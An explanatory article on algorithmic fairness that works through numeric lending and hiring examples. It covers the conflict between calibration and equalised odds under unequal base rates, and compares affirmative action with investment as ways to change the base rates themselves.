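# Affirmative action and investment as ways to make algorithmic decision systems fairer

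## Unequal base rates and the two places to intervene

Lenders, employers, universities and public agencies use predictive models to help decide who gets a loan, a job, a university place or public assistance. Algorithmic fairness is the study of when such decisions are fair to groups, usually defined by race, sex or class. Most proposals in the field change the model, through its input data, its scoring method or its passing score. A smaller body of work proposes changing the population as well. An institution can use affirmative action, deliberately selecting more people from a worse-off group, or investment, paying for the things that make people qualified, such as teaching or a subsidy.

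When two groups differ in the share of their members who are qualified, a model that makes mistakes cannot in general meet all the common standards of fairness at once, though it could if the shares were equal.

### A lender and two groups

Suppose a bank makes small one-year loans. A model uses each applicant's income, debts and payment history to produce a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that the applicant will repay. The bank earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $150 on each default, so it breaks even on an applicant whose chance of repaying is 0.6. It therefore sets its threshold, the lowest score it accepts, at 0.6. The model, the threshold rule and the bank that applies the rule together make up a decision system.

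"Qualified" here means only that an applicant has the trait the decision-maker wants, which in this example is that they would repay a loan. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and 500 in group A and 300 in group B would repay. The base rate, the share of a group's applicants who are qualified, is 0.5 for group A and 0.3 for group B.

Because the model is imperfect, the bank sometimes accepts a person who will default (a false positive) and sometimes rejects one who would have repaid (a false negative). The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people the bank accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of qualified people it rejects. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn in *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, that credit analysts often label default as the "positive" outcome, which swaps the meaning of the two errors. Here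 a positive is always an acceptance.

Three criteria dominate the debate about whether such a bank is fair:

- Demographic parity: the bank accepts the same share of each group.
- Equalised odds: the false positive rate is the same in both groups, and so is the false negative rate.
- Calibration: people with the same score repay equally often, whatever their group.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they were dissatisfied with demographic parity. A bank could satisfy demographic parity, they point out, by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever repayment rates differ between groups, yet it is hard to call a lender discriminatory for lending to exactly the people who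 will repay. Under equalised odds, a person who would repay has the same chance of a loan in either group. Calibration has a more practical appeal, since a loan officer can interpret a score of 0.7 the same way whichever group the applicant belongs to.

### Why the criteria conflict

The conflict came to public notice through criminal justice. ProPublica, a news organisation, examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it found, the tool had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races. Both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why, using an identity that holds for any yes-or-no decision:

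FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate, FPR and FNR are its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of accepted people who are qualified. The identity follows from these definitions. In a group of N people, the bank accepts pN(1 − FNR) qualified people. For each of them, it also accepts an average of (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified people, which makes pN(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV in total. Dividing this total by the (1 − p)N unqualified people in the group gives the false positive rate.

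Now suppose the bank has a PPV of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both groups. In group A it accepts 400 of the 500 good borrowers and 100 of the 500 bad ones, a false positive rate of 20%. In group B it accepts 240 of the 300 good borrowers and 60 of the 700 bad ones, a false positive rate of 8.6%. A bad borrower in group A is more than twice as likely to get a loan as one in group B, even though the bank applies the same threshold to everyone. The bank can equalize the false positive rates by changing its rule for group B, but then its PPV or false negative rate will differ between the groups.

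| Group and rule | Accepted, of 1,000 | Accepted who repay | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Group B, same PPV and false negative rate as A | 300 | 80% | 8.6% | 20% |
| Group B, same error rates as A | 380 | 63% | 20% | 20% |
| Group B, same acceptance rate as A | 500 | 60% at most | 29% at least | 0% at least |

The last row shows the best case, in which the bank finds all 300 good borrowers in group B. It still has to fill the other 200 places with people who will default.

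In Chouldechova's data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so error rates had to differ between the groups at any cut-off where the ratings were equally reliable. A false positive here is a person wrongly rated dangerous, and the group with the higher base rate has more of them. These errors harm the defendant, whereas a false positive in lending is more like a benefit to the borrower, at least until they default.

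Calibration does not guarantee equal PPV. Two groups can have perfectly calibrated scores and share a threshold of 0.6, but if the accepted members of one group mostly score around 0.9 and those of the other around 0.7, their repayment rates will differ. The identity therefore leaves a small gap in the argument. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) closes it by working with the scores directly. The paper requires calibration within each group and two balance conditions, which extend the idea of equal error rates to scores. The average score of qualified people should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of unqualified people. The paper proves that a scoring method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

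The proof is short. If the scores are calibrated, then adding up everyone's score in a group gives the number of qualified people in it. Write y for the average score of the qualified and x for the average score of the unqualified. Dividing by the size of the group gives

(1 − p)x + py = p

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. But, as before, if the qualified average 0.8, the unqualified must average 0.2 in group A and 0.086 in group B. With different base rates, the only pair that satisfies both equations is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. With equal base rates, the two equations are identical and have many solutions. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so it covers human judgement too. Accepting approximate fairness helps little. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a method can come close to meeting all three conditions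 only where prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal.

Adding demographic parity makes the criteria even harder to satisfy together. A bank with perfect foresight would accept 500 people from group A and 300 from group B, which satisfies calibration and equalised odds but violates demographic parity. All three criteria can hold together only if base rates are equal, and even then they are not guaranteed to hold.

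This matters in American credit, where base rates differ widely by race. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) links credit records to census and tax data for over 25 million people. By age 30, 73% of Black Americans had fallen at least 90 days behind on some bill or debt in the previous four years, compared with 36% of White Americans. *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues, 2025) found that 8.3% of Black borrowers and 2.3% of White borrowers defaulted within two years of taking out the loan.

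The same data show the conflict between calibration and balance. Among people with a credit score of 650, Bakker and colleagues found that 61% of Black and 47% of White individuals fell seriously behind on payments in the next four years. The score is therefore too generous to Black borrowers by the standard of calibration, and building race into it would widen the average gap between Black and White scores from 100 points to about 130. But the abstract of the 2025 version of *Credit Access in the United States* reports that Black individuals receive lower scores even than others with the same future repayment behaviour, which makes the score too harsh on them by the standard of balance. No re-scoring can satisfy both criteria, and the researchers conclude that meeting them requires narrowing the gap in delinquency itself.

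Elzayn and colleagues found a similar split among people who had sent nearly identical mortgage applications to several lenders. Among those who got a loan and did not default, Black applicants were 6 percentage points less likely to have had every application approved, which suggests that lenders were too strict with them. Among borderline applicants, whom one lender accepted and another refused, Black borrowers defaulted more often, which suggests that lenders were too lenient with them. However, default models that underestimate risk for Black applicants could produce the same pattern.

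### Adjusting the model or changing the population

Most responses to the theorem intervene on the model and leave the base rates unchanged. A typical example is the procedure of Hardt and colleagues, which takes a finished score and adjusts the decisions without retraining. It equalizes error rates by setting a separate threshold for each group, sometimes randomizing decisions near the cut-off. It does not change the applicants' prospects.

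Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that the standard formal treatment of classification assumes that acting on a prediction cannot affect the outcome it predicts. They add that this assumption often fails. For example, a school that learns which students are likely to drop out may help them, and then fewer drop out.

Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, build their case on this failure. People respond to the rules institutions use to judge them, and an institution that anticipates the response can steer it. Researchers have usually dismissed the equal-base-rates exception, they write, because they assumed that policymakers have no control over who turns out to be qualified. They call the usual approach of relaxing the criteria, or satisfying them at different times, "avoidance". They aim instead for "resolution", which means removing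 the inequality that makes the criteria conflict.

This idea predates research on algorithmic fairness. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn, 2022) compares algorithmic fairness with the economic theory of statistical discrimination, in which employers use group membership as a clue to skill they cannot observe. Work on algorithmic fairness typically takes people's traits as given, but in many of the economic models workers decide whether to acquire a skill based on how they expect employers to treat them. Employers therefore partly determine the base rate.

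There is decent evidence that real base rates can change. Bakker and colleagues studied children whose families moved between counties at different ages. Each extra year of childhood in a place where delinquency was one percentage point lower reduced the child's own adult delinquency by 0.02 points. They estimate that childhood exposure explains at least half of the differences between hometowns, and adult income accounted for at most a tenth of that effect. It is therefore hard to treat repayment rates as a fixed property of groups. The study does not identify a programme that would change these rates, and its findings suggest that it is rather late to start when a lender first meets people at 22.

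The two main ways to intervene on the population, that is, to change people's qualifications or circumstances, are affirmative action and investment. Affirmative action is a selection rule that deliberately favours members of a worse-off group, through a lower threshold, a quota or a required acceptance rate. Investment is spending meant to make people qualified. The two are easy to tell apart at the extremes. A free bookkeeping course for anyone who wants to start a business is only investment, while a quota for a prize that changes nothing in the winner's later life is only affirmative action.

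Affirmative action and investment can overlap, because accepting someone can itself improve that person's prospects. Suppose the bank lowers its threshold for group B to 0.5. On a borrower who scores 0.5, it expects to earn $50 and lose $75, a net loss of $25. If nothing about the borrower changes, the $25 is the cost of the preference. If the loan pays for a van that brings in steady work, and the borrower returns a year later with a score of 0.65, the bank has made a $25 investment that it may get back. Bakker and colleagues cite earlier studies that found benefits from access to credit, including one on student loan limits and one on the incomes of borrowers' children. But a loan can also harm the borrower, since a default may leave them worse off than a refusal would have.

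A lower threshold for one group can be either affirmative action or investment, and the threshold alone doesn't show which. Hardt and colleagues use group-specific thresholds to equalise error rates in a fixed population. A bank could adopt the same thresholds in the hope that more members of group B will be creditworthy in five years. Both would make the same decisions today, but the first is judged by its results for current applicants and the second by its effect on future ones.

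The choice also reflects an older disagreement about equality of opportunity. The textbook's next chapter, *Relative notions of fairness*, describes three views. On the narrow view, institutions should treat people alike if they are alike now. On the intermediate view, decision-makers should discount differences that stem from past injustice or bad luck. On the broad view, society should be organized so that people of similar ability and ambition can end up in similar positions. Treating equal scores equally fits the narrow view, while affirmative action best fits the intermediate view and investment the broad one. Some writers question whether changes made outside the model should count as "fairness" at all.

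### When the gap is in the records

The base rates discussed so far are facts about people, but an institution has only labels, the recorded outcomes it uses to train and test its model. Labels can be wrong in ways that differ by group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* separates two questions about any gap in base rates: whether the data are accurate and, if they are, what caused the gap.

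If 500 people in group B would repay, just as in group A, but faulty records list 200 of them as defaulters, the measured base rate is 0.3 and the true one is 0.5. The remedy is better measurement. Training courses for group B would waste money, because its members are already as likely to repay as those of group A. A lower threshold for group B might help, but it would be a crude correction of the records' error and hardly a preference. Equalising error rates would not help, because the bank would calculate them from the faulty records.

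A label can also accurately record something other than the outcome that matters. Models of reoffending usually learn from arrests, which depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes. In credit, the delinquencies that Bakker and colleagues counted were most often unpaid phone, television, electricity and gas bills that had gone to collection, followed by medical bills. Such bills help predict later delinquency, so lenders have reason to care about them, but missing a phone bill at 23 is quite different from defaulting on a mortgage.

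Lenders also observe repayment only among the people they lend to, so Elzayn and colleagues know the default rates of borrowers but not the base rate among all applicants. If lenders have held one group to a higher standard, its approved members will look safer than the group as a whole. The duplicate applications partly solve this problem because they show whether some people whom one lender refused repaid another, but they provide no repayment data on people whom every lender turned down.

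Even data on who belongs to which group can be misleading. VantageScore inferred race from ZIP codes and reported no difference in delinquency by race among people with the same score. Bakker and colleagues, who studied the company's score, reproduced that result but found a difference when they used individual records of race. They attributed most of the discrepancy to the use of ZIP codes.

For credit in the United States, the evidence suggests that the gap is mostly real. Late payments and delinquencies statistically explain a further 65% of the Black–White difference in scores, after allowing for the type and age of people's first accounts and for the practice of adding children to a parent's credit card. Worse loan terms for Black customers are an unlikely explanation, since utility contracts are largely standardised. A real gap may still have unjust causes, but correcting the records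 would not remove it, because the records are accurate. In those cases, it makes sense to ask whether selecting or supporting people differently would change who is qualified.

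## How accepting more people from a worse-off group changes that group

If a bank lowers its threshold for a worse-off group, more of the group's members get loans, and more of them default. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether this leaves the group better or worse off. In their model, applicants with the same credit score are equally likely to repay, whichever group they belong to. Repaying a loan raises a person's score, defaulting lowers it, and being refused a loan leaves it unchanged. They measure the effect on each group as the change in its average score after one round of lending.

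Suppose a lender earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default, while repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default removes 150. For an applicant whose chance of repaying is p:

expected profit = p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

expected score change = 75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

The lender makes money on average from applicants whose chance of repaying is above 0.80, but a loan raises an applicant's expected score whenever that chance is above 0.67. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, call applicants between these thresholds "investment candidates". On average, a loan to someone with a 0.75 chance of repaying costs the lender 0.25 and raises the borrower's score by about 19 points. Below 0.67, both sides lose on average. At 0.5, the loan costs the lender 1.50 and lowers the borrower's score by 37.5 points on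 average.

Some lenders can profit from loans that lower borrowers' scores on average. With the same score changes, the bank described earlier, which breaks even at 0.60, would profit from borrowers between 0.60 and 0.67 while their average score fell. Jabbari and Wang call these people "extractive candidates". Liu and colleagues prove that a profit-maximising lender never lowers a group's average score, but the proof works only if there are no such borrowers. They assume there are none because a lender loses the whole sum in a default and earns only interest on a repaid loan, which should always make it the more cautious party.

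### When an equal acceptance rate helps, does nothing or does harm

Suppose that of every 1,000 applicants in group B, the worse-off group, 100 have a 0.9 chance of repaying, 200 have a 0.75 chance, 300 have a 0.5 chance and 400 have a 0.2 chance. With no intervention, the lender accepts only the top 100, which raises the group's average score by 5.25 points. If it also accepts the 200 investment candidates, who have a 0.75 chance, the average rises by 9 points, the largest possible gain. Each further loan lowers the average. The gain falls back to 5.25 points when the lender accepts 40% of the group, and to zero at 54%. Liu and colleagues call the relationship between the acceptance rate and the change in average score the "outcome curve" and prove that it never has more than one peak.

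Under demographic parity, the lender still chooses the common acceptance rate. Suppose that 60% of group A have a 0.9 chance of repaying and 40% have a 0.5 chance. If the lender raises the common rate from 10% to 30%, it gains 0.50 on each extra member of A and loses 0.25 on each extra member of B, so the increase is profitable if B makes up less than two-thirds of applicants. If it then raises the rate from 30% to 60%, it still gains 0.50 on each extra member of A but loses 1.50 on each extra member of B, so the increase is profitable only if B makes up less than a quarter.

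| Rule, and group B's share of applicants | Acceptance rate | Average score change, group B | Average score change, group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10% of B, 60% of A | +5.25 | +31.5 |
| Equal rates, B over two-thirds | 10% of both | +5.25 | +5.25 |
| Equal rates, B between a quarter and two-thirds | 30% of both | +9 | +15.75 |
| Equal rates, B under a quarter | 60% of both | −2.25 | +31.5 |

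The same rule can therefore help group B, harm it or have no effect on it. It harms B when B is a small minority, because the lender would rather make bad loans to a few members of B than turn away many good customers in A. Liu and colleagues prove that this happens whenever B is small enough and accepting its members at A's usual rate would lower B's average score. In this example the rule never closes the gap in scores. At best it stops the gap from widening, and only because the lender lends less to A.

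Equalising false negative rates, which Hardt and colleagues call equality of opportunity, is often less harmful. If B makes up a tenth of applicants, the lender would accept about 51% of B under this rule, and B's average score would rise by 1.3 points instead of falling by 2.25. That is still worse for B than having no rule. The criterion can also backfire by reducing the number of loans B gets. This can happen when B has a few excellent borrowers and many very bad ones, because a profit-maximising lender may then already accept a larger share of B's good borrowers than of A's.

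If the lender underestimates group B's chances of repaying, it lends to too few of the group's members to begin with, so a required acceptance rate can go higher before it does harm. In the example, if the 300 people the lender gives a 0.5 chance of repaying really have a 0.75 chance, accepting 60% of the group raises its average score by 14.6 points. The lender could also overestimate a group's chances. Bakker and colleagues found more missed payments among Black than White Americans with the same credit score. If that pattern holds among borrowers, extra loans at a given score would help Black applicants less than a model with one repayment curve for everyone predicts.

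Liu and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, in which the lender decides how much profit it is willing to give up and uses that budget to raise group B's average score as far as possible. In the example, the lender can make loans to all 200 investment candidates by giving up 50 units of profit for every 1,000 applicants in B, and it has no reason to go further. The result doesn't depend on the size or make-up of group A. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes a way to build this kind of goal into training, using data on how earlier decisions affected people to find the most accurate model that meets limits on delayed impact. Both methods require the institution to know how its decisions affect people, which is much harder to measure than an acceptance rate.

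### What happens to the people refused, and what happens next

In Liu and colleagues' main model, refusal does no damage. They note that a refused application can lower a real credit score, though only slightly compared with a default. Refusal can also do other harm, such as when a small business closes for lack of credit. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, run simulations in which a refused applicant loses 50 points. On that assumption, a loan is better than a refusal for anyone whose chance of repaying is above 0.44. The 300 members of group B with a 0.5 chance of repaying would lose 37.5 points on average if accepted and 50 if refused, so the 60% acceptance rate that harmed group B in the table becomes the best of the three. Whether an equal acceptance rate harms the group can therefore depend on how much damage refusal does, which lenders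 rarely measure.

Williams and Kolter (2019), in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, model lending over many rounds, with both refusals and defaults damaging a group's prospects. When lenders maximise profit separately in each group, the richer group can get richer and the poorer one poorer. Under any of a family of fairness rules, including demographic parity and equality of opportunity, the groups converge. Convergence doesn't guarantee a good result, since a single fixed threshold can leave both groups worse off than either was at the start. It also requires the lender to estimate repayment chances correctly. If the lender misjudges the two groups by different amounts, no rule in the family makes them converge, except in trivial cases. In Liu and colleagues' one-round model, by contrast, underestimating the worse-off group strengthens the case for a fairness rule.

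Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, study the same long-run question with fewer assumptions about how people change. They define social equality as a state in which the two groups' base rates have become equal, wherever they started. In their model the institution can see exactly who is qualified, so without a rule it accepts all the qualified people and nobody else. A group's base rate, π, then changes from one round to the next:

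next π = π × f₁ + (1 − π) × f₀

Here f₁ is the share of qualified people who stay qualified and f₀ is the share of unqualified people who become qualified. Both depend on how many qualified and unqualified people the institution accepts from the group. This could be because acceptance brings training, or because people change their effort in response to the rule.

An institution can meet demographic parity in two ways. With the earlier base rates of 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B, "under-acceptance" means accepting 30% of each group, which turns away two-fifths of A's qualified members. "Over-acceptance" means accepting 50% of each group, including 29% of B's unqualified members. Mouzannar and colleagues show that the more profitable choice depends on the size of the groups and on how much the institution gains or loses from each kind of applicant. If it gains 1 from a qualified person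 and loses 4 on an unqualified one, it will choose over-acceptance only if group A makes up at least 80% of applicants.

Under-acceptance is the more reliable way to make the groups equal. It works from almost any starting point if qualified people are at least as likely to stay qualified as unqualified people are to become qualified. But the population ends up no more qualified than it would have been without the rule, and possibly less. Over-acceptance may leave group B stuck at a lower level, but when it does make the groups equal, the population ends up at least as qualified as it would have been without the rule. Mouzannar and colleagues relate this to the "mismatch hypothesis", the claim that admitting less qualified people reduces the number who are qualified later. In their analysis, whether the hypothesis holds depends on whether over-acceptance makes the groups equal.

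In other cases, the groups would have converged without any rule, and over-acceptance can stop them from converging. But if they would have converged slowly and over-acceptance speeds this up enough, the institution itself earns more in total.

The model's generality is also a limitation, since f₁ and f₀ can be almost any functions and the paper does not estimate them for a real institution. Mouzannar and colleagues also point out that a group's measured base rate can change because different people apply. A university that attracts stronger applicants from group B has not necessarily made anyone more qualified.

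### The long-run price of fairness

Jabbari and Wang use Liu and colleagues' model to work out what narrowing the gap costs the lender. They sort applicants into four categories:

| | Expected score rises | Expected score falls |
|---|---|---|
| Lender expects a profit | Profitable and improving | Extractive candidates |
| Lender expects a loss | Investment candidates | Unprofitable and degrading |

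Like Liu and colleagues, they assume there are no extractive candidates. Their fairness rule caps the gap between the two groups' average scores after the lender has made its decisions. The "price of fairness" is the largest share of its profit that the lender could have to give up to obey the rule.

Keeping the two groups' average scores close can cost the lender almost all its profit in a single round. In the example that proves this, the groups start with almost the same average score, everyone in group A is certain to repay, and the lender exactly breaks even on everyone in group B. A loan raises a group A member's score a great deal but a group B member's hardly at all. To keep the averages close, the lender has to refuse nearly everyone in group A, its only source of profit, and this does almost nothing for group B.

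Jabbari and Wang also prove that the price can be high when the groups are nearly identical. In their example, almost everyone in both groups is in the lowest category, which the lender never accepts, and only a small fraction of each group differs. But a smaller fraction also limits how far apart the group averages can move. If 1% of each group differs and scores run from 0 to 1, a permitted gap of 0.05 costs the lender nothing. The price is high only if the permitted gap is much smaller than the fraction of people who differ.

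Over many rounds, an investment candidate's score rises on average with each loan, so a borrower who loses the lender money this year may be profitable in five years. The early losses stop while the later profits continue, so the losses eventually become a negligible part of the total. Jabbari and Wang therefore propose that the lender start by lending to everyone in the top category and all the investment candidates, from both groups, and keep lending to those who have repaid every time. They state that, with a probability of at least 99%, this eventually reduces the gap in average scores by at least β/2, where β is roughly group A's lead among the people whom the lender is willing to accept. The price of fairness falls to about the size of the failure rate.

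However, the theorem assumes that hardly any of the accepted people fail. Their chance of failure can be at most β divided by the top score and by a large constant. Since β cannot exceed the top score, a constant of 100 means a failure rate of 1% or less. At that rate, the lender loses money on an applicant only if a failure costs it more than 99 times what a success earns. A lender that earns 1 and loses 4 would make a healthy profit on everyone who meets this limit. It would have no investment candidates, so the theorem would not describe any investment. Under the policy, a borrower who defaults once also never gets another loan.

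The lowest category is a bigger problem because the policy never lends to anyone in it. In the earlier example, this category contains 700 of every 1,000 people in group B and 400 of every 1,000 in group A. Even if every investment candidate succeeded, the lender would eventually accept 30% of group B and 60% of group A.

The proof also treats the remaining gap in average scores as coming only from the scores of people in the lowest category, which is correct only if that category makes up the same share of both groups. Suppose that 60% of A and 30% of B score 95 out of 100 and almost never fail, while everyone else scores 10. The group averages are 61 and 35.5, a gap of 25.5 points. Once the policy has lifted all the high scorers to 100, the averages are 64 and 37, so the gap has grown to 27 points, whereas under the theorem it should have shrunk by about 14.

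A second theorem allows higher failure rates by having the lender make many loans to each person before it updates their score. It assumes that a loan raises the expected score of every applicant, which removes the lowest category by definition. For 100 rounds with score changes of +75 and −150, the theorem would also require more than 5,000 loans per person per round.

In both theorems, a dollar earned in the distant future is worth as much as a dollar lost today. The cost of fairness is also low partly because a lender that maximised its long-run profit would invest in the same people anyway. The results are therefore better evidence for the value of planning for the long run than for the claim that fairness costs lenders little.

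The simulation is more convincing because it allows frequent failures. Jabbari and Wang created one million artificial applicants, 70% in group A and 30% in group B, with average scores of 90 and 70 out of 100. The chance of success rose linearly with the score, so a typical member of B failed about 30% of the time. They compared four policies over 100 rounds. The first maximised immediate profit, the second maximised expected score growth, the third maximised profit while keeping the gap in average scores below a small limit, and the fourth forced the expected gap to zero in every round. The score-growth policy, which represents investment, reduced the gap and earned more than the other three.

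The published settings probably have the lender's and applicant's penalties for failure swapped. According to the appendix, the lender loses 2 and the applicant loses 14 points after each failure, while both gain 2 after each success. A typical member of B would then be an extractive candidate, and a policy that maximised score growth would refuse them, which contradicts both the result and the paper's assumptions. If the penalties are swapped, a typical member of B would need about 16 rounds of loss-making loans before becoming profitable. Jabbari and Wang acknowledge that the lender must be able to absorb the initial loss.

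Any such result also depends on the models' assumption that a person whose score rises has become more likely to repay. A real credit score can rise simply because a repaid loan shows that the borrower was already reliable, which gives the lender useful information but doesn't change the group's base rate.

### When the fairer policy is also cheaper

Valdrighi and colleagues show that after a single round, a fairer policy can leave a decision-maker, such as a lender, with lower losses than a less fair one. They start with a set of candidate policies, based on historical data, that balance the lender's losses and fairness differently. On that data, a fairer policy never has lower losses. They then apply each policy for one round, update everyone's score, and measure losses and fairness again in the resulting population. If a fairer policy now does at least as well on both measures and better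 on one, it "post-deployment dominates" the less fair policy.

The paper's main theorem defines fairness by the position of the worst-off group, following the philosopher John Rawls. It applies to people in that group on whom the lender would exactly break even. If accepting them leaves them, on average, less costly to the lender than refusing them would, then some fairer policy dominates every policy that gives fairness little or no weight.

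To see why, take the lender that earns 1 when a loan is repaid and loses 4 when the borrower defaults. It breaks even on average when it lends to someone with a 0.80 chance of repaying. Suppose that repaying raises the borrower's chance to 0.90. The next loan then has an expected profit of 0.50, so the first loan is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 in the next round. If the borrower defaults, the lender refuses them next time and loses nothing more. For any borrower who starts at the break-even chance, the gain is the cost of a default multiplied by the increase in their chance after repaying, here 4 × 0.10. It is positive whenever repaying makes the borrower more likely to repay again.

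The argument is weaker if fairness means making the groups' outcomes equal. The lender may then also accept fewer people from the better-off group and lose future good customers from that group. For the argument to hold, the gain from the worse-off group has to outweigh that loss, and the worse-off group must not overtake the better-off one.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested this on American credit scores, which run from 300 to 850, using 500,000 simulated applicants, 88% of them white and 12% Black. The lender earned 1 on a repaid loan and lost 5 on a default, so it broke even when the probability of repayment was 0.83. A default lowered a borrower's score by 150 points, and a refusal lowered an applicant's score by 50. The most profitable score threshold on the old data was about 655 for Black applicants and 600 for white ones. In each setting, they found the smallest weight on fairness,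 from 0 to 1, that produced a policy no fairer policy dominated.

| Points gained by repaying | Chance of repaying above which a loan raises the expected score | Smallest undominated weight on fairness | Threshold for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 550 |

The threshold for white applicants did not change. The more a borrower gains by repaying, the further the lender should lower the threshold for Black applicants, if the law allows separate thresholds. In the first row, Black applicants still face a higher threshold than white applicants because in these data they are less likely to repay at the same score. When fairness was defined as equal outcomes, the advantage disappeared. The lender raised the threshold for white applicants to as much as 700, and its losses after deployment were lowest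 when it ignored fairness.

These comparisons count only the lender's losses after the scores have changed. They leave out the losses on the first round of loans, which are the investment itself. This omission makes little difference for a very small cut in the threshold, because the extra borrowers are close to the break-even point. But a cut from 655 to 580 reaches people well below that point, and a lender would have to weigh those first losses against the later gains.

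Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that a measured improvement can come from people becoming less qualified. Suppose an institution judges its policy by accuracy, which counts refusing a good borrower as a mistake. If it refuses people with a 0.5 chance of repaying, it is wrong about half of them. If it accepts them instead, many default and their scores drop. If their chance of repaying falls to 0.1, the institution now refuses them and is wrong about only a tenth of them, so the damage its loans did to their credit has made its decisions more accurate.

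The researchers produced this effect with the same credit data, in an extreme case where defaults lowered scores and nothing could raise them. As the lender gave fairness more weight, it accepted more Black applicants, their average chance of repaying fell, and measured accuracy improved. A lender that counted only profits and losses on the loans it made saw no such improvement. False negative rates can mislead in a similar way. If refusal damages people's prospects more than default does, a stricter threshold can reduce the number of qualified people the lender turns away, because some of those it refused are no longer qualified.

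## How preferential selection changes the incentive to become qualified

In the lending models, a person's prospects change after a lender has made its decision. But people often decide whether to become qualified years before they apply. A student has little reason to train for a job if she thinks employers will reject her even with training or hire her even without it. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, include both problems in one model of hiring.

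### How identical groups settle at different base rates

The two groups in the model are equally able. Becoming qualified has a cost, c, which varies from person to person but in the same way in both groups. Everyone wants the job, which is worth ω to them whether or not they can do it well. Employers cannot see who is qualified. They see only each applicant's group and the result of an imperfect test. A person becomes qualified if

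ω × (true positive rate − false positive rate) > c

The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom employers accept, so the difference in brackets is how much becoming qualified raises a person's chance of getting the job. This difference is zero if employers accept nobody or everybody, and the incentive is strongest somewhere in between.

Employers interpret a test result according to their beliefs about the applicant's group. If they think most of its members are qualified, they assume that an applicant with an ambiguous result is qualified too.

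Suppose the job is worth 1 and people's costs of becoming qualified are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test result is pass, unclear or fail. Qualified people get an unclear result 60% of the time and otherwise pass. Unqualified people get an unclear result 20% of the time and otherwise fail. Employers earn 1 on a qualified hire and lose 4 on an unqualified one.

| Whom employers accept | Chance of the job if qualified | Chance of the job if unqualified | Share who become qualified | Acceptance rate |
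|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Passes only | 40% | 0% | 40% | 16% |
| Passes and unclear results | 100% | 20% | 80% | 84% |
| The same, plus half of failures | 100% | 60% | 40% | 76% |
| The same, plus three-quarters of failures | 100% | 80% | 20% | 84% |
| Everybody | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Employers break even on accepting people with unclear results if 80% of those people are qualified. If 80% of a group are qualified, 480 qualified and 40 unqualified people out of every 1,000 members get unclear results. Someone with an unclear result then has a 92% chance of being qualified, so employers accept unclear results, and 80% of the group find it worth becoming qualified. If only 40% of the group are qualified, 240 qualified and 120 unqualified people out of every 1,000 get unclear results, and the chance is 67%. Employers therefore reject unclear results, and only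 40% of the group find it worth becoming qualified.

Both beliefs are therefore self-confirming, and both are equilibria. If employers believe that 80% of group A and 40% of group B are qualified, they will be right, even though the groups started out identical. They would be wrong only if they attributed the gap to an inborn difference. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) traces the idea to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who in 1973 shifted the explanation of discrimination from employers' preferences to their beliefs.

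Even an employer who understood this problem couldn't fix it alone. Workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet, so one firm's policy barely changes their incentive. A regulator could give both groups the same incentive by ordering all employers to treat workers with the same test result the same way, regardless of group. But Coate and Loury doubt that a regulator could see everything an employer takes into account, and give the example of an outsider trying to judge whether two tenure decisions applied the same standard. They therefore study a rule that is easier to enforce, which requires employers to accept the same share of each group.

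### Two ways to reach equal acceptance rates

Before the rule, employers accept 84% of group A and 16% of group B. The rule is meant to get employers to accept members of B with unclear results, so that more members of B train and 80% of each group ends up qualified. The rule would then no longer constrain employers, and the regulator could drop it.

What happens instead can depend on the size of group B. Accepting everyone in B with an unclear result raises the group's acceptance rate only to 52%, because only 40% of its members are qualified at first. To close the rest of the gap, employers must either accept people from B who failed, losing 4 on each, or reject people from A with unclear results, giving up an average profit of about 0.62 on each. If B makes up 100 of every 1,000 applicants, employers can narrow the gap by one percentage point by accepting one more person from B who failed,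 which costs 4, or by rejecting nine people from A, which costs about 5.5, so they accept the person from B. If B makes up 200 of every 1,000, the same change requires accepting two people from B who failed, which costs 8, or rejecting eight people from A, which costs 4.9, so they reject the people from A. The two options cost the same when B is about 13% of applicants.

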